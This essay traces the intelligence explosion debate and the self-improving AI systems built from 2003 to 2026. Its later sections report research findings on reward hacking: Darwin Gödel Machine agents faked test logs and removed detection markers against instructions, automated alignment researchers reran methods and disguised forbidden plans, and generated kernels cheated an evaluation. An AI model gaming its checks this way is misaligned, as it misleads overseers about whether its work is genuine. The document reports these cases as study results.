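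A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of motivation or active prevention, such as a ban. The definition leaves out diminishing returns, because otherwise the conclusion would amount to saying that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought that lack of motivation or active prevention was the most likely defeater. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might ban the research, they agreed that it would not, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993.

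The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium on Chalmers's paper. In his response, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers expressed thanks for 26 contributions but was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Philosophers wrote much more about whether a computer copy of a person would be that person than about this thesis, which decides whether there would be an intelligence explosion.

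### Sandberg's survey of the models

Anders Sandberg, by then a researcher at Oxford University, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010), they range from accelerating change and intelligence explosion to the point where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. He also compared the equations that people had proposed. Many of them resemble

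dX/dt = gX^φ,

where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. As in Yudkowsky's halving series, any power above 1 makes X infinite on a finite date. With X starting at 1 and g at 2 per cent a year, that takes 500 years for φ = 1.1 and 100 years for φ = 1.5.

Some economists had ruled out values of φ above 1 because they imply infinite knowledge, which is impossible. Sandberg thought this was a mistake, since physicists still use the equations of gravity, which also produce infinities. A growth model can describe the approach to a transition well even though some unmodelled factor must intervene before knowledge becomes infinite.

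One of his examples was Solomonoff's infinity point, whose date depends on how much money goes into AI. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, one level of spending leads to the infinity point in under five years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Large cuts cause only short delays because the feedback soon matters more than the initial budget.

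Sandberg's firmest conclusion was that small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that growth would be extremely rapid if skilled minds became cheap to copy. He warned that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. Nearly all the models described economies, populations or technology in general, and he found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the subject.

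*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), a collection from an academic publisher, included essays by both supporters and critics. The plural title was useful because it presented the singularity as a set of hypotheses. Each has to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this will cause a break in human history, so critics could ask for evidence of each part. The volume also reprinted Horvitz and Selman's report. A comment printed with the report suggested that the most important way to secure a good outcome was better collaboration between people and computers, much as Vinge had argued in 1993.

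### What Yudkowsky wanted measured

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took up the problem that Sandberg had identified. A machine can use its thinking to get a larger brain, a faster brain or better algorithms, each of which increases its capacity to think. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much it gains each time, which he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He had compared this process with nuclear fission in 2007, and now he used the history of the first reactor to discuss its timing. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. By analogy, an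 AI that can rewrite its own software could improve much faster than one that needs a new chip factory for each improvement.

Yudkowsky described three positions. Each is an inference from a different part of the historical record:

| Position | Evidence for it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle (returns below 1) | On many computing tasks, each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more computing | AI remains too expensive to replace most skilled people |
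| Combustion (returns slightly above 1) | The world economy, full of inventive people, has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, and people have some time to react |
| Explosion (returns far above 1, with short delays) | Evolution did not need ever longer periods to produce each large gain in human ancestors' intelligence | One system improves itself very quickly |

Yudkowsky proposed a way to choose between the competing views. Each side would write its view as curves relating investment to output, state which historical observations would rule out which curves, and explain how the curves constrain one another. Everyone could then see if a position was wrong. He hoped economists would take up this work.

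He did not make the measurements himself. He guessed that an explosion would need something well beyond an improved compiler (a program that translates and optimises other programs) but well short of a very fast John von Neumann working on many problems in parallel. He attributed the width of this range mostly to ignorance, but all of it lies well below Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### Bostrom's ratio

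Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reduced the question of speed to one fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that people and machines apply, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If people and the system each supply one unit of effort a month and recalcitrance is 26, intelligence rises by 2/26, or about 0.08 units, in the first month.

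What happens next depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system starts with an intelligence of 1, its own effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and people's effort stays the same.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 7.5 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Stays at 26 | 10.5 months | 2 years | 3.3 years |
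| Rises with the square of intelligence | 2 years | 12 years | 56 years |

The top row, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, reproduces the figures that *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes from one of Bostrom's models. With the same machine and the same initial effort, intelligence can grow explosively or almost stop growing, so the formula is useful for organising the argument but does not settle it.

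Bostrom thought a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) was highly likely. He gave reasons to expect AI near the human level to be easy to improve. For example, if the first AI were a brain emulation, programmers could soon simplify it or emulate other people. An AI trained on a small database could learn more by reading the Library of Congress. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, found such cases plausible but thought they supported only an early burst of improvement, which need not last.

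Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper gives Bostrom's basis for the top row. Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. If the effort behind that doubling had stayed roughly constant, recalcitrance must have fallen as fast as intelligence rose. Both steps are open to doubt, because it is unclear that computers had become more intelligent in proportion to their speed, and research effort had grown enormously.

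### Why the word fell out of use

By 2014 many of those who took the argument most seriously had stopped using the word "singularity". Sandberg reported that some critics recommended avoiding it because it had so many meanings, and that people dismissed the idea as unphysical because they thought it required a mathematical infinity. In 2013 Yudkowsky stressed that the intelligence explosion was a different thesis from the general economic speed-up that people by then often called a singularity. Bostrom complained of the word's "techno-utopian connotations" and mostly wrote about superintelligence instead.

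The move away from the word "singularity" also had a commercial reason. The Singularity Institute sold its annual summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and published Yudkowsky's report that April. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper about how society should get ready for very rapid progress, uses the later vocabulary. Philosophers who debate whether the claim is true have kept "singularity hypothesis" as a technical term.

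### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written a widely used neural network library, rejected the idea of an isolated mind improving itself. In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, a body and an environment. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long on the sea floor. A person with an exceptional brain but no education would not achieve much, because most human ability lies in books, tools and institutions. Improving one brain would therefore do little unless everything around it improved too.

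Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces better instruments and methods, which help to produce more science. Yet it takes a rapidly growing number of scientists to keep progress roughly steady.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet within weeks. He argued that human brains evolved to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers, yet people have gone to the Moon, so an intelligence suited to one environment can work far outside it. No mind could do well in every logically possible world, but a mind only needs to exploit the regularities of this one. Chimpanzees given human books would still not build a civilisation. In his view, Chollet had mistaken the small differences between human brains for the limit of what a better brain could achieve.

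Yudkowsky made the stronger case on generality, but a narrower version of Chollet's point about the environment still holds. A mind needs feedback to learn, and sometimes that feedback cannot be sped up. A few weeks before the essay appeared, DeepMind had reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself. After three days, it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and play it millions of times, which is not possible with a clinical trial. AI research lies somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive.

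In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. Thorstad suggests this measure as one way to make claims about growing intelligence precise.

### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputed only the supporters' claim that intelligence would then grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. He thought this claim was extraordinary and needed much better evidence than they had offered.

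Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a modest difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to invent a computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad first objected that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The example is therefore little evidence that general intelligence brings design ability with it.

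Thorstad next argued that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

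This is good evidence against an explosion if the number of researchers is fixed, but AI would increase that number. Suppose that each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. With a constant workforce, successive doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. If machines do the research and their output doubles along with their ability, the same doublings take 12, 9 and just under 7 months, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, progress slows down even when machines do the research. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough.

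While the research needed for each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, doubling every two years. A research workforce that had grown as fast as transistor counts would have grown far more than the 18-fold required.

Thorstad also objected to measuring intelligence by transistor counts. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cited a study that found exponential growth in the computing applied to chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, but only linear gains in performance, which supports Yudkowsky's "fizzle" with better data.

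The chess and Go results depend on the scale, however. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the ratio of scores. Chalmers had foreseen this problem. Neither scale is the right one for an intelligence explosion, because the relevant measure is how much faster a better system can do AI research.

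Thorstad also expected bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Mining, factory construction and power supply are likely to be among the slow parts. Such bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt a transition within hours, but a tenfold acceleration would still fit a century of progress into a decade, a prospect that MacAskill and Moorhouse use as a chapter heading.

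Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author answered recent critics along similar lines in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argued that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. In a discussion of the paper, one reader objected that identical copies of an AI are not like additional researchers, because they share blind spots. The co-author replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less talented ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can learn a different speciality. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would produce groupthink.

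### People and money, from the summit to the laboratories

While philosophers debated the argument, some of the people around the Singularity Institute were starting companies. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, completed a doctoral thesis in Switzerland in 2008 with the title *Machine Super Intelligence*. In it he developed a definition that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. An agent's intelligence is its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

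intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V.

Here V is the agent's expected score in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets a weight of about a millionth. Nobody can compute K in general, so the definition is an ideal rather than a practical test.

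The weighting comes directly from Solomonoff's algorithmic probability, which makes it one of the clearest intellectual links between the early theorists and the later laboratories. Chalmers cited Legg's thesis when discussing whether intelligence is a single measurable thing. Legg also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute.

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to Cade Metz's history of the field, *Genius Makers* (2021), they used the occasion to meet the investor Peter Thiel, a major donor to the institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. The summit's part in raising money is well attested, but there is little evidence that it affected the company's research.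 DeepMind's early systems combined neural networks with learning from rewards, two methods that university researchers had long studied.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which helped bring about a rival, OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. The two men and several others announced OpenAI that December, with Thiel again among the backers. Altman's email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

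Altman had also read the theorists. In a blog post of February 2015 he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence. In a second post he thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, for commenting on drafts. The posts show that he knew the argument and some of the people behind it ten months before OpenAI's launch. They don't show that the argument moved him to start the company, but he later said something close to that. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The remark was short, came seven years after the launch, and was partly meant to tease a man who by then wanted such laboratories shut down.

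## How self-improving systems have been built, 2003 to 2026

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-director of the Swiss research institute where Shane Legg later wrote his thesis, published a design for a machine that would improve itself. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician. Good and Vinge had assumed that an intelligent machine would recognise a better design when it found one. Schmidhuber required the machine to prove that the design was better, which turned out to be impractical. Later engineers measured improvements instead, so what their systems can improve depends largely on what a computer can score.

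### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to his survey *2006* (2007), its programmers first write axioms describing the hardware, the starting software and whatever they know about the machine's surroundings. They add a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing, for example by its expected future reward over a series of tasks. The software contains an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher.

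The searcher generates programs, each paired with a proof. When it finds a proof that running the paired program would change the software in a way that raises utility, the machine runs that program. The change can affect any part of the software, including the proof searcher. People have no part in the process after it starts.

Schmidhuber also proved that each such rewrite is the best available, in a particular sense. The machine could instead keep searching for a better rewrite, so a proof that a rewrite is useful must show that making it now is better than searching further. The machine therefore cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one it could have proved worth waiting for. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he added that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not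 find one either. But engineers rarely prove that a change is useful; they test it instead.

The search is too slow to be practical. Schmidhuber suggested a version of Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side and gives longer ones less time. A program 100 bits long gets about one part in 2^100 of the time, so it takes roughly 10^30 times as long to finish as it would alone. The machine could switch to a faster search if it proved that the new one was better, but it would have to use the slow search to find that proof.

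The other problem is that most useful changes cannot be proved useful, and a faster computer would not solve it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a program that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that helps in one setting may make the model perform worse in another. No practical set of axioms captures these dependencies. The obstacle from Löb's theorem also applies, because a machine that replaces its proof searcher has to trust the proofs that the new searcher will find.

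### Neural architecture search

In November 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a method for a much narrower problem, designing the layout of a neural network. One network, the controller, writes a description of another, choosing the number and size of its filters layer by layer. A computer then builds and trains the second network and measures its accuracy on examples not used in training. The method uses this accuracy as a reward to adjust the controller, making choices that led to high scores more likely. In their main image-recognition experiment, Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way.

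The controller became better at proposing networks, but its own design never changed. Zoph and Le also fixed the list of choices, the training procedure and the data. None of the 12,800 image classifiers could take over as controller, so the process stopped after one level. The experiment showed that a computer could test thousands of designs without a person inspecting any of them.

### AlphaEvolve

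AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to computer programs of many kinds. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

1. A user writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores, and a starting program in which comments mark the parts that may change.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, together with other successful programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
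3. A language model replies with edits, each of which pairs a piece of the old code with its replacement.
4. A computer applies the edits and runs the new program on easy tests first, then on harder ones if it does well.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

In the first version, a small, fast Gemini model made most of the proposals and a larger one occasionally made better ones. The database keeps a variety of good programs, because a search that always builds on the current best program may miss a better approach. It draws on one method that evolves several populations separately and another that keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one.

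AlphaEvolve can improve the instructions in its own prompts, but its models' weights, the rules for selecting programs and the evaluation function all stay fixed during a run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts who used the system spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions.

Google DeepMind's public announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important Gemini kernel (a small program that does core arithmetic on a chip) by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Such work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

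The Gemini result shows an AI system speeding up the training of the models it runs on, but the feedback is weak. A 23 per cent increase in speed saves about 19 per cent of a kernel's running time. If that reduced total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent. Faster training also doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at proposing programs unless Google uses the time saved to train a stronger model. Novikov and colleagues did find that stronger models gave better results, so AlphaEvolve can contribute to its own improvement, but only through a new generation of Gemini.

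AlphaEvolve did well in mathematics, where a computer can check many answers exactly. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the best previous one that could be applied recursively to larger matrices, needs 49. The team also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

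A year later, Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had taken no more than two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own figures, but the method works elsewhere. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

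### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits programs that other people want improved, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and their co-authors built it in 2025 at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but instead of requiring a proof that a rewrite would help, they tested each rewrite on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. Sakana AI says Schmidhuber has since joined the company.

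The program is an AI agent that writes code. Engineers call the software around its language model the scaffold. At the start, the scaffold had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. High scorers with few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
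2. A language model reads the logs of that agent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive, and stronger agents attempt more tasks.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. The system had added finer editing commands, a record of earlier failures, and several attempts at each task, with a model choosing between them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A program that always built on its latest version did less well, which supports the use of an archive.

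On the other benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. Part of the gain on the sample was probably luck, since the best of many agents on a small sample is likely to have done unusually well by chance. The changes also helped with another model. When the team replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the SWE-bench scaffold, the improved version solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the original 19.0 per cent.

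The language model's weights, the benchmark, the archive's rules and the method for choosing parents all stay fixed. People set these up and can inspect every change afterwards, but they don't approve changes during a run. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that SWE-bench's maintainers had checked, but not the best commercial agents.

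Zhang and colleagues assumed that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself, because improving itself is a coding task. They tested this with a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and its progress soon slowed, which is evidence for their assumption. However, the benchmark measures only how well an agent fixes bugs in other people's projects, which is not quite the same skill as having good ideas for new tools.

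The experiment also produced cheating. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes agents that wrote fake logs of software tests they had never run. The logs became part of the model's own context, and it later treated the tests as passed, so this was partly an error rather than a trick. The team then set up a separate run to fix the problem, with a score that depended on special markers showing when a tool had really run. After only two changes in its lineage, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing wrong. The team caught this by reading the recorded changes. They had already hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

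### Systems that carry out whole studies

Research includes choosing a question and writing up the answer, and there is no obvious way to score either step. With AI Scientist-v2, in April 2025, Sakana AI attempted to automate the whole process for machine-learning research. A language model suggests an idea, searches for related papers and writes code for an experiment. It then explores a tree of variations, fixing scripts that crash and extending those with the most promising results. Finally, it writes a paper, and a model that can read images criticises the figures.

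Sakana AI submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One received review scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed. People had chosen the broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger number. Sakana AI judged that none was good enough for the main conference. The system automated research but did not improve itself, since it neither learned from the reviews nor changed its own code.

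Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave their agents a problem that could be scored more clearly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. The study covered ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models it tries to correct are much smaller.

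Four agents first survey the literature. Five others, the automated researchers, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours and share results on a forum. Each proposes a method and writes a short paper on it before seeing any results. A separate model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. Training with the method then runs for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores the result.

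The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline).

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1 has closed half the gap. The scoring program combines these fractions from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.53 but score 0 here, so a method cannot win by ignoring one benchmark.

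The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours on them. The best automated method outscored the best human idea on all seven problems that these people addressed, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while the people closed 20 per cent.

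The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150, while the human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. The result is better evidence that cheap trial and error works on such problems than that the agents had better ideas. At the study's figure of $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding graphics processors. That would pay a human researcher for 6.4 hours.

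The test for side effects was also rather weak. The scoring program rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan, and some involved more than one kind of cheating. Rerunning was the only kind that produced a top-three result.

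In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. After more than 50 attempts, its best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, against 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 had spent the 60 hours raising the model's score on that same audit. The corrected model did not go on to do the next round of research.

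### The research literature of 2026

By 2026 there were enough of these systems to form a field. On 26 April researchers met in Rio de Janeiro for a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR's page for the workshop described the subject as "no longer a speculative vision" but a practical problem of system design. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers for the workshop, ranging from automated AI research to agents that improve the look of academic presentations. Many of these authors evidently use "recursive self-improvement" for any system that revises its own output or learns from its own data, a looser sense than Good's argument requires.

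The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot change the archive or the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent from 2024 and Hyperagents from 2026, that can rewrite even the procedure they use to modify themselves. They are closer to Schmidhuber's design, which can rewrite any part of itself, but they lack its proofs.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a different weakness, which is that an agent's own score poorly predicts whether its descendants will be good. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the machine's designers judge an agent by its whole clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on a task instead of between rounds.

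It is harder to show that a self-improving system has become better at improving itself. A higher final score is not enough, because a program can produce a steady series of gains without getting any better at making them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies of self-improvement, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive. They propose a swap test, in which researchers give an early and a later version of the improving program the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results. If the later version does better, the program has become better at making improvements.

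Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four ran this comparison properly. Only 22 per cent of the 90 studies tested two or more complete runs, so for most of the systems nobody knows whether a second run would work as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier is useful, but it is not a swap test because its two runs soon had different agents to work on. Few researchers have checked the recursive part of recursive self-improvement, so it has the least evidence for or against it.

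### How scoring limits each loop

Every loop above depends on a computer deciding which changes to keep, because people cannot inspect thousands of them. The time each decision takes limits the number of rounds. An automated researcher whose experiments take 30 minutes can run at most 96 in a row in 48 hours. If each experiment meant training a large model for three months, 96 of them in a row would take 24 years. Running experiments in parallel gives more attempts per round, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

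A test's accuracy matters as much as its speed, because most proposed changes are useless. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, gives figures for autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the code for training a small language model. Of about 700 changes, 20 were kept, and together they cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by 11 per cent. If 20 of 700 changes help and a test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others, it will accept 34 useless changes, more than the number of good ones. If later changes build on the useless ones, the errors can accumulate.

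Luck alone can look like progress when the best of many agents is selected. Suppose 80 agents are all as good as the original, each with a 20 per cent chance of solving each task. If each attempts 50 tasks, the best will score about 35 per cent on average. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes this illusion. Chen and colleagues' review mentions REUSE, a method that accepts changes under a strict statistical guarantee. In its developers' experiments, the share of false acceptances was zero, compared with up to 20.7 per cent under earlier methods.

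Better statistics do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. The same review describes a model trained against its own judgement, which accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for. Exact checks are safer only if they cover everything that matters. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that Sakana AI had used language models to write faster kernels, with claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Some of the kernels were bogus because the system had cheated the evaluation.

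Matrix multiplication is the easiest case to score automatically, since a computer can verify the result exactly. A kernel's speed is almost as easy to check if the test also confirms that the output is right. A model's honesty is much harder to measure, and there is no automatic test for whether a research question was worth asking. Novikov and colleagues therefore limited AlphaEvolve to problems that don't need manual experiments. A loop can run for a long time without people if the score is fast, accurate and complete. Otherwise, people have to supply the missing judgement, which limits the loop to their pace.

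Recursive self-improvement includes three kinds of work, some easier for a computer to score than others. Changes to the scaffold are the easiest to test because a new version can run immediately. Changes to training code can be judged only after a model is trained, though a small model may be enough. The hardest kind is designing and training a successor that then carries out the next round itself, which is what Good had in mind. None of the systems described here does all of that.

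| | Improving the scaffold | Improving the training code | Designing and training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Prompts, tools and workflow around a model | Kernels, training scripts, training methods and data | The next model as a whole, including its architecture, data and training |
| What tests the change | Tasks with automatic scoring | Running time, or the scores of a small trained model | Broad tests of the finished model, including its ability to do research |
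| Time for one test | Minutes to hours | Seconds to hours | Weeks to months |
| What stays fixed | The model's weights and usually the rules of the search | The agent that proposes changes and the score it aims for | Potentially only the goals that people set |
| Where people act | Choosing the benchmark and reviewing changes | Defining the score and deciding what to use | Setting goals, allocating computers, judging results and approving release |
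| Examples | Darwin Gödel Machine, Live-SWE-Agent | AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel, autoresearch, automated alignment researchers | No complete example; Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 covers one stage |

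## Automated AI research as a laboratory goal, 2025 and 2026

No company has built an AI system that designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. But OpenAI has set dates for two steps in that direction, and Google DeepMind has put a manager in charge of recursive self-improvement. Sam Altman used Vinge's vocabulary to describe the work in a blog post before OpenAI announced its dates.

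### Altman's gentle singularity

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), a post dated 10 June 2025, opens with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman did not explain "event horizon" or use the term again. He seems to have meant that the process has begun and there is no turning back, because he added that the takeoff had started. He can hardly have meant that nobody could see what was coming, because he went on to predict that AI systems would probably work out new insights in 2026, that robots might do physical tasks in 2027, and that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

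He did not argue for this directly, but he described several feedback loops. Income from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. Robots might one day mine the materials, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Such loops build momentum, but investors can still stop paying for data centres. Vinge's argument about competition between states is a better reason to expect the process to continue.

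Altman thought the most significant use of AI might be to speed up AI research. Scientists had told him that they were two or three times as productive as before AI. He imagined doing a decade's research in a year or a month, 10 or 120 times the present speed. He called AI's help to researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that it is not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. Fortune (2025) also took him to mean researchers using AI to build better AI, not fully automating the research.

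Better tools for researchers may never lead to automated research. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, and people have directed the work on every generation. A fall in the share of research decisions that people have to make would be a clearer sign of progress towards Good's chain of machines.

Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential curves do look this way from every point, so nothing in the curve's shape marks an event horizon. He expected life during the transition to feel "impressive but manageable", which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's claim that our models would stop working.

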